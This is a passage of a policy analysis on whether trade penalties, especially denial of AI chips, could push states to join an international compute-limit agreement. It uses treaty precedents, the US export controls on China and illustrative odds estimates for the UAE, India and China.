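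By 2025 only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt has long linked its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons. After a quarter of a century, the convention's trade bans had not persuaded these states to join. Syria joined in 2013, within weeks of a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. International inspectors later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again after joining.

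### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets non-binding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It periodically checks how well countries apply them, according to Lawfare's review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weaknesses and a "blacklist" of the worst offenders.

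Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks do much of the enforcing. They see a listed country as risky and move money elsewhere, which makes it more expensive for the government to ignore the standards. Morse finds that the lists significantly increased the number of states with laws on terrorist financing. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report preliminary results that, like some earlier ones, cast doubt on market pressure as the explanation. Governments might instead respond to embarrassment or to diplomatic pressure from the United States, for example.

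If Morse is right, a compute agreement could publish a list of states that refuse inspection and leave lenders and insurers to act on it. Chip sellers would be less likely to act without a legal ban. A bank that drops a small, risky country loses little business and avoids trouble with its regulators, while a chip company would be turning away some of its best customers. The FATF's demands are also easier to meet than a compute limit, because a government can pass a law against terrorist financing and then rarely enforce it. Iran and North Korea were still on the FATF's blacklist in 2025, after more than a decade there.

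### The tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett (2000) points out that no state has to join a treaty, and other states may be unable to force a member to comply. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) concludes that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that a trade restriction might do this. In Barrett's model, trade restrictions work only once enough states have joined the treaty.

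Suppose there are 21 identical states, and each gains 1 unit from trade with each of the 20 others. Joining the treaty costs a state 5 units, net of its gains from its own restraint. A state benefits from other members' restraint whether or not it joins, so this benefit does not affect its choice. The treaty bars members from trading with non-members.

If *k* other states have joined, staying out costs a state *k* units of trade. Joining costs it 5 units plus its trade with the 20 − *k* states still outside. It joins when

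*k* > 5 + (20 − *k*), or *k* > 12.5.

The last column of the table shows what joining would cost if members lost nothing by penalising outsiders.

| Other states that have joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Cost of joining if the penalty is free to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 19 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| 13 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

In the model, a state does better to join only if at least 13 others already have. Each new member then makes joining more attractive to the rest, until all 21 are in. The model includes nothing that would lead the first 13 to join, and a treaty with no members is as stable as one with 21. If the penalty costs members nothing, the threshold falls from 13 to 6.

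Treaties commonly deal with this by taking effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes such rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice show in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that states with a reason to free-ride may still accept a binding minimum, though the treaty then attracts only some of them. In the example, a minimum of 14 members would be enough, because none of the 14 would gain by leaving and the other seven would do better to join. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals.

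Barrett also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Credibility is hardest to achieve at the start. In the example, if only four states had joined, each would have to give up trade with 17 others, and outsiders would have good reason to doubt that any member would do so.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) simulates a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can force foreign sellers to lower their prices, so in the model it benefits the country that imposes it.

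The simulation divides the world into 15 regions and tests tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. No region joins without a tariff. With a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff is enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and with a target of $50, a 5 per cent tariff secures nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff leaves some regions outside. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions would rather pay the tariff than join.

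Nordhaus calculates whether the United States would gain by joining at a price of $25, assuming the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. Of that $52.3 billion difference, $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs the United States would charge on the remaining outsiders, and $15.6 billion from avoiding tariffs on its own exports.

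That gain depends on outsiders not retaliating. Canada's response to American tariffs makes that doubtful, and Altiorem, summarising another modelling report, notes that retaliatory tariffs can cancel out the environmental gains by reducing global welfare. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) model a complete embargo instead of a tariff and find that it can stabilise an agreement in some conditions but is unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive in others.

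Chip denial is closer to an embargo than to Nordhaus's tariff, because members lose sales when they impose it. Holdouts would also have to give up much more to join. The $8.2 billion cost of joining for the United States was about a twentieth of 1 per cent of its GDP. In the earlier illustration, a holdout hoping to win an advantage valued its AI work at 15 to 30 per cent of a year's output, or 3 to 6 per cent a year over five years. That is more than fifty times as much, so the success of low tariffs in Nordhaus's model is weak evidence about a state of that kind.

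### Whether 20 per cent is enough

The middle-powers proposal sets its threshold at a fifth of world GDP and population, which corresponds to about four states in the 21-state example. With four members, a state outside the coalition would lose 21 units by joining and 4 by staying out, so the coalition would not grow and its members would be tempted to leave. Even if members lost nothing by imposing the penalty, four would be too few unless a state lost less than 4 units by joining.

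The first penalties would cover only AI goods and services, so their effect would depend on the members' share of those markets, which GDP and population measure poorly. The European Union and India together have slightly more than a fifth of both world GDP and world population, so they could bring the agreement into force on their own. They could withhold ASML's lithography machines, but they have none of the leading makers of AI chips or memory. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together could stop most production of advanced chips, but they have only about 7 per cent of world GDP and less than 3 per cent of world population.

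The 20 per cent rule is therefore better suited to showing that many governments are serious than to coercing those that refuse. A rule closer to Montreal's, such as one requiring members to supply at least two-thirds of the world's advanced AI chips, would suit coercion better. Import penalties would also need large buyers among the members. The modelling report that Altiorem summarises finds climate coalitions unlikely to stay stable without the United States and Europe, because trade sanctions get their force from the large imports of those two markets. But neither superpower is likely to be a founding member of a coalition formed to restrain them.

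### Trade law

As members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), most governments have promised not to discriminate between their trading partners and not to ban imports or exports. A restriction on trade with non-members of a treaty can break both promises unless an exception covers it. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows measures to protect health or conserve natural resources, provided that they do not discriminate arbitrarily. This is the most likely defence for the Montreal bans, which no government has formally challenged at the WTO. The bans are easier to defend because they exempt non-members that prove they are meeting the limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would deny chips even to non-members whose AI work is harmless.

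A coalition that refused to sell chips to holdouts would more likely rely on Article XXI, which lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that panels may review whether such an emergency exists. The coalition could defend refusing to sell chips under Article XXI more easily than it could defend a tariff on everything a holdout exports. Nordhaus accepts that the uniform tariff conflicts with current law and proposes amending the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation.

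A WTO ruling against the penalty might have little direct effect, because the organization's appeals body has not functioned since 2019 and a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. The greater danger is that non-members would regard the penalty as illegal and feel entitled to retaliate.

### How the treaties change the estimates

These treaties support a higher estimate for a state that has no frontier AI industry and buys its chips from members. The earlier estimate for an undecided state was 38 per cent, or about 50 if it relies on the coalition for both chips and defence. If nearly all the chip suppliers are members and the coalition helps with costs, a chance of about 70 per cent that such a state signs within five years seems reasonable. Without those suppliers, the lower figures are safer. All these figures are projected from other fields, and the 70 per cent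 is based on treaties that mostly required little of new members, at least at first.

The treaties do not justify raising the estimate for a state that already has a large AI programme. The chemical convention's trade bans have not persuaded the states that stayed out for security reasons to join, and the CFC producers joined when they were offered money and a ten-year grace period. A compute limit could include payments, but a ten-year delay would defeat its purpose.

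The 70 per cent figure also covers only signing. A small state might join to keep its chip supply and still rent its computers to a holdout.

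## Checking the estimate against the chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. No other large trade restriction has been aimed at AI computing power, so these controls are the best evidence of how well denying a country chips works. They are much weaker evidence of whether trade penalties can change a government's policy, because Washington has never offered to lift them in return for a change in China's AI policy.

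### How the rules changed

The Commerce Department's first rules covered every chip above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just under them, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025 the department began to require licences for the H20. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

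TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so restricting only exports from the United States would have achieved little. The 2022 rules therefore also applied to chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, which every leading factory uses. TSMC had to comply whatever Taiwan's government thought. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own list of restricted buyers.

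The Netherlands and Japan make machines that American firms cannot replace, so Washington negotiated with them and reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023. That July, Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands had withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for some of the next most advanced. South Korea adopted no comparable controls. Washington let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American tools, but in December 2024 it restricted the two firms from selling China high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

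This arrangement has lasted much longer than the grain embargo on the Soviet Union, without the kind of standing organisation that Drezner found very useful. But it took effect slowly. Chinese firms stocked up on the machines they could still buy, and accounted for nearly half the value of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the rest of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country had a cap of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, which it could double by signing a security agreement with Washington. Approved cloud companies could build in capped countries beyond that limit. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions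 in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that such a company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to the penalty in the compute-limit drafts. It would have limited chip sales to states that had done nothing wrong and allowed larger sales to those that accepted conditions. Enforcing it could have shown how many states would accept. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

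In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the rule that followed in January, officials review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China of half the quantity sold to American customers. By 11 May the department had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to congressional figures in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

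Far fewer seem to have reached China's AI companies. Beijing also restricts H200 imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026 without giving a reason. It had reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the previous quarter, enough to buy fewer than 80,000 chips at the 2025 price of an H100. The 600,000 figure must therefore include several quarters' shipments or be too high.

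On 16 November the department moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips going to any data centre that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries access to computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. Because of the risk of diversion, sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

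### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Their share had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, or about 3 per cent of the world total. Including them raises China's share to about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, which would put China's share between about 6 and 12 per cent. Customs records suggest a similar share, with about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 ending up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 per cent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

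For comparison, Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China would otherwise have kept a similar share, the controls cut China's computing power to between a quarter and a half of what it would have been. This is only a rough guide, because Chinese firms may have rushed purchases in 2023 to beat tighter rules, and American companies have since greatly increased their own spending.

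Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If a quarter is rented, a country that owns 8 per cent of the world's computing power can use nearly 11 per cent.

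### How much of it was smuggled

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips, because nobody can count them directly. The first starts with the chips allegedly diverted from legal channels, which indictments and press investigations put at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then assumes that these cases make up probably about a quarter of the real total, but possibly anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the quantity each one handles. The two methods give 530,000 and 700,000.

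CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That is broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimate, but Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so trade statistics are a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade networks, identified 50 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total.

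A hundred H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about four months, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 times that number. The controls have limited how much AI work China can do, but they could not have kept China below a ceiling that low.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and points to independent measurements that show a roughly constant gap. After the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model, DW (2026) reported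 a lag of just a few months.

Stanford's AI Index found a much larger change. It puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead, compared with a lead of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The lag in months could still be steady, because scores on a fixed test bunch together as models approach the maximum, which can shrink the gap in points.

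Chinese developers have stayed much closer to the frontier than their share of the hardware would suggest. They can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and some seem to have trained on banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from buying.

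The lag does not measure how much the controls slowed China, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them. The controls' effect is easier to see in the size of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Tencent's president said the November 2026 rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China".

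### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Critics of the controls point to Huawei's growth. The company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Nvidia supplied 90 per cent of China's AI computing power before the controls (Epoch AI, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*), but by late 2025 its share of the Chinese market was close to zero. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to supply 86 per cent of a $67 billion market by 2030 (Wccftech, *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*). American officials seem to share the critics' concern, as they allowed H200 sales partly in the hope of slowing China's drive for independence (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*).

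Supporters of the controls look at how much computing power Huawei can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and about equal to the computing power Washington had licensed for sale to China by May. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed higher production by Huawei than Epoch AI does, and still expected Huawei's output to fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

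Huawei still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that the stockpile will run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors as TSMC does in the same area. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030.

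Both cases can be right, because Huawei can dominate a market that is short of chips while making very few by world standards. But they disagree about what would have happened if Nvidia had kept selling. IFP argues that Huawei would not have grown much more slowly, because it is short of chipmaking tools, not customers, and Beijing can reserve customers for it. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and has recently turned away American chips it could have had. The controls probably still helped Huawei, since Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia had to look elsewhere. No study yet seems to separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's own policy.

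Belfield claimed in 2024 that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. That has held up so far, though Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease considerably by 2028. His view that stockpiling offers little protection looks weaker, because the foreign memory Huawei had collected by the end of 2024 helped supply its production for about two years.

The controls on chipmaking machines have probably done more than the controls on chips. A smuggler can hide AI chips in an ordinary shipment of servers, but a lithography machine fills a room and needs regular service from its maker. A coalition that could enforce only one of these controls should probably choose the one on machines, although it would not affect the chips a holdout already had.

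### A penalty without a demand

Chinese leaders could not have ended the controls by limiting training runs or admitting inspectors, because the United States had not asked for either. Washington wanted to keep advanced computing away from China's armed forces and preserve its own lead. Pape would call this economic warfare. In the earlier inequality, *q* (the chance that the penalty stays after the target yields) was close to 1, so China had almost nothing to gain by yielding.

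Washington's moves to loosen the controls did not depend on how China develops AI. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia and a meeting between Trump and Xi. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

The tariffs of the same period did come with a demand. The United States had imposed a 20 per cent tariff on China over its exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Trump halved it in October 2025, saying that Xi had promised to work hard to stop the exports, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. A promise of effort is easy to make and hard to check, so this is weak evidence about whether tariffs would get a state to accept permanent inspections.

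China's response to offers of American chips matters more for a compute limit, because the drafts treat legal access to chips as a reward for joining. When the United States offered H20s and H200s on fairly easy terms, Beijing kept many of them out and considered requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones. A government that expects to be cut off again will value access less than its companies do, so *B*, the benefits of joining, might be small for China.

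### Rare earths and the Busan truce

China retaliated mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars and missile guidance systems. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Its position in refining these metals is about as dominant as TSMC's in advanced processors.

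In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. On 9 October China announced a much broader rule, described in Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Like the American chip rules, the rule applied to goods made in other countries. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Three weeks after China's announcement, he and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea.

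| Measure | After the Busan truce | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth rule of October 2025 | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths | Unchanged | No reported change |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| American controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
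| American fentanyl tariff | Cut from 20 to 10 per cent | Ended by the Supreme Court's February ruling |
| American ban on Blackwell chips | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Analysts interpreted the deal differently. Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* reports that Tobin Marcus, a strategist at Wolfe Research, thought China had used rare earths and a boycott of American soybeans to force tariffs down. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS saw both sides withdrawing measures they had introduced that year. Kilcrease's reading fits the export controls better. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States suspended its affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions. Each country had announced its measure only weeks earlier. China's retaliation stopped the United States from widening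 its controls for a time, but did not make it lift the chip controls of 2022 and 2023.

It also did not prevent the November 2026 rule on rented chips. China threatened countermeasures but then extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. As with sanctions, China may gain more from threatening to reimpose the controls than from doing so.

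A holdout that can retaliate has reason to doubt that the coalition will maintain its penalty, which lowers *p* in the inequality. If *p* fell from 90 to 50 per cent in the earlier example, the holdout's expected loss from refusing would fall from 18 units to 10. It would lose 12 by yielding, so it would refuse.

China's October rule applied to exports to every country, so Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms would also have suffered. Imposing penalties jointly, as the middle-powers proposal suggests, would not protect members from a measure that applies to all of them. Rare-earth stockpiles and alternative suppliers would help, but members would need to arrange them before the penalties began. Few other holdouts control a material that the coalition cannot replace.

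### How the chip controls change the estimates

The controls give no reason to raise the estimate of 10 per cent or less for an adversary that already has an AI programme and faces no threat of force. China's ability to retaliate and its lack of interest in American chips with conditions attached are reasons to lower the estimate for China.

Chip denial needs a separate estimate. If all five main chip suppliers take part, a coalition might limit a rich holdout with its own chip industry to between a quarter and a half of the computing power it would otherwise have, probably until about 2030. This projection rests on one case and depends on how much Nvidia would have sold to China without the controls. A holdout with no chip industry might get less, since it could only smuggle chips or rent computing power. But it would also need fewer chips to reach a low ceiling, and the coalition would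 find a small number of missing chips harder to notice.

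## Working out estimates for four kinds of holdout

A forecaster can combine the adjustments for relations, threats, coalition and stakes into an estimate for a particular state. The four examples are the United Arab Emirates, which hosts data centres that run on American chips; India, a large state with ties to several blocs; China, facing a coalition led by the United States; and the United States, facing a coalition of middle powers.

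The probabilities in these examples are illustrative projections from other kinds of dispute, not measured rates for AI agreements. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude in their statistical appendix that current methods and theories cannot reliably predict whether sanctions will succeed. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which judgements a forecast depends on.

A state counts as joining if it signs and admits inspectors within about five years and the penalty contributed to its decision. To count as complying, it must also stay within the limit and keep no large undeclared cluster.

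### The United Arab Emirates: a host that depends on imported chips

The Emirates plan a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt cluster built with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres* (2026). At the earlier ratio of 10,000 H100s to 10 megawatts, the campus would power about 5 million H100s. Washington has so far approved a tiny fraction of that number, authorising the Emirates in 2025 to buy up to 35,000 chips, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

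In July 2026, the US Commerce Department let the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. That permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies, and EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the rule has no criteria for becoming one. Nearly all the chips come from Nvidia, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals.

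Ordinary trade gives Washington much less leverage, since American goods trade with the Emirates was about $34 billion in 2024, only a few per cent of the Emirates' total. Chips give it more. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, delaying the whole Abu Dhabi campus by a year would cost about $25 billion, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the Emirates' annual output, though foreign partners would bear some of the loss.

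The Emirates could retaliate by selling some of their investments in the United States, which exceed $1 trillion, but that would hurt them too. A greater danger for the coalition is that Washington would not want to punish the Emirates. The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by citing their help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Pakistan's usefulness to Washington once protected its nuclear programme in the same way.

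### The calculation step by step

The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 30 per cent gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Each feature of the case multiplies the odds by a factor. Dividing the final odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a chance.

| Step for the Emirates | Factor | Odds | Illustrative chance of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
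| Starting rate for a major policy change | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| Friendly relations with the main sender | 1.7 | 0.73 | 42% |
| Threat made before the state has decided | 1.4 | 1.02 | 51% |
| Standing organisation that includes the main chip suppliers | 1.26 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Less frontier AI work to give up | 1.5 | 1.93 | 66% |

The factor for friendly relations comes from the HSE data, in which sanctions for other major policy changes succeeded against 5 of 9 cordial targets, or 56 per cent. That gives odds of 1.25, which is 2.9 times the starting odds of 0.43. Applying the full factor would only reproduce the 56 per cent, and with nine cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 81 per cent. Halving the adjustment, as before, means taking the square root of 2.9, which is 1.7, and gives an estimate of 42 per cent. This is slightly higher than the earlier 38 per cent for a friend,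 which came from a pooled estimate across many studies.

For an undecided state, the possibility of yielding to the threat raised the chance of joining from 30 to about 38 per cent, multiplying the odds by 1.4. The Emirates are a good candidate for this adjustment. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a paper on American aid and sanctions threats, argues that targets yield more readily to threats that are credible and costly. Washington could refuse to renew the Emirates' licence exemption in April 2027 unless they accepted the limit. They would then risk losing a benefit they already have, on a date they already know.

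The coalition factor of 1.26 corresponds to the rise from 30 to 35 per cent given earlier for a strong organisation with no major supplier outside it. It assumes that Washington would enforce the penalty.

The last factor is mostly judgement. In the HSE regression, a modest goal multiplies the odds of success by about four. Half of that adjustment, a factor of two, might suit a state with no AI developers. A factor of 1.5 seems safer for the Emirates, because they train their own models and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The result is close to the 70 per cent suggested by the trade-restricting treaties for a state with no frontier AI industry.

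### Avoiding double counting

Friendship, trade and a costly penalty overlap, so applying a full factor for each would inflate the estimate. The full factors of 2.9 for friendly relations and four for a modest goal would raise the Emirates' chance to 90 per cent. Doubling the odds for dependence on trade, and again for a costly penalty, would raise it to 97 per cent, which is more confidence than the sanctions record justifies.

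The HSE data allow a rough estimate of the overlap. Across all goals, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.9 with each step from antagonistic to neutral to cordial relations. In the regression, which holds trade, cost, regime type and other features constant, the factor is 1.65. That is close to the 1.7 in the table, which is another reason not to use 2.9.

The same problem affects the starting rate. The low estimate starts from Pape's 6 per cent (odds of 0.0625). The high estimate starts from 47 per cent (odds of 0.89), the earlier TIES rate for senders that carry out every threat. That rate already includes targets that gave in to threats, so the high estimate leaves out the factor of 1.4. For the Emirates, the low estimate is 22 per cent and the high estimate is 74 per cent.

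### From joining to complying

In 11 of the 19 HSE successes on high policy goals, the sender largely or entirely reached its goal. Multiplying the chance of joining by that share, 58 per cent, gives a rough estimate of real compliance. The low and high estimates use 36 and 77 per cent, the ends of the share's 95 per cent interval.

This gives the Emirates a central estimate of 38 per cent for compliance. The government could sign sincerely and still lose control of some of the chips. Before 2025 Washington blocked large chip exports to the Gulf for fear that they would end up in China. In November 2026 the Emirates were among nine American partners that promised to safeguard sensitive AI technology, but checking who uses every rented chip is harder than making that promise.

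### India: a large state with several partners

India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS with China and Russia. The United States bought about a fifth of India's goods exports in the year to March 2025, while China supplied about a sixth of its imports. American trade penalties could therefore hurt India, but it has other partners to turn to for many goods.

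India has few alternative sources of advanced AI chips. It makes none of its own, and a government scheme had provided only about 38,000 AI processors of various kinds by late 2025. Companies have announced one data centre of three gigawatts and two of one gigawatt each, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which warns that projects of several gigawatts are riskier to complete outside the United States and Europe. If all three were completed, they could hold about as many chips as the Abu Dhabi campus.

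Indian firms also supply the drugs for roughly four in ten American prescriptions, mostly generics. Restricting those exports would be powerful retaliation, but the firms would lose their largest foreign market.

India's record as a target is discouraging. The HSE data include three attempts to restrain its nuclear programme, by Canada in 1974 and by the United States in 1978 and 1998, and all three failed. India has also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it might object less to an agreement that bound the strongest states equally, which that treaty does not.

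For India, the factor for relations is 1, since HSE rates them as neutral in all three nuclear disputes. The threat factor is 1.4 because India has not yet had to decide. The coalition factor is 0.78 because senders that want India's help against China may grant exceptions. This corresponds to the earlier fall from 30 to 25 per cent for an informal coalition. The factor for stakes is also 1, since India's small frontier industry makes joining easier but its attachment to its autonomy makes it harder. The odds are 0.43 × 1.4 × 0.78 = 0.47, or a 32 per cent chance of joining.

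China's membership would matter a great deal. Finke imagines an agreement that both NATO members and China sign. India would then have nowhere to buy large numbers of advanced chips, and exceptions would be harder to justify. A coalition factor of 1.26 would raise India's chance of joining to 43 per cent.

### China facing a coalition led by the United States

China has the second-largest stock of AI computing power. It held 15 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031 puts its current share at about 11 per cent by electrical power, above the 8 per cent implied by the earlier ownership estimate, which includes smuggled chips. Part of the difference is probably due to less efficient chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

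The United States bought about 15 per cent of China's goods exports in 2024, though tariffs reduced the share in 2025. The European Union, Japan and South Korea together bought more than a fifth. A full embargo by all of them would be costly for China, but it could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and it has experience of putting pressure on one government at a time. In 1992 it imposed sanctions on France over arms sales to Taiwan. France stopped the sales, although China's economy was then about a third the size of France's.

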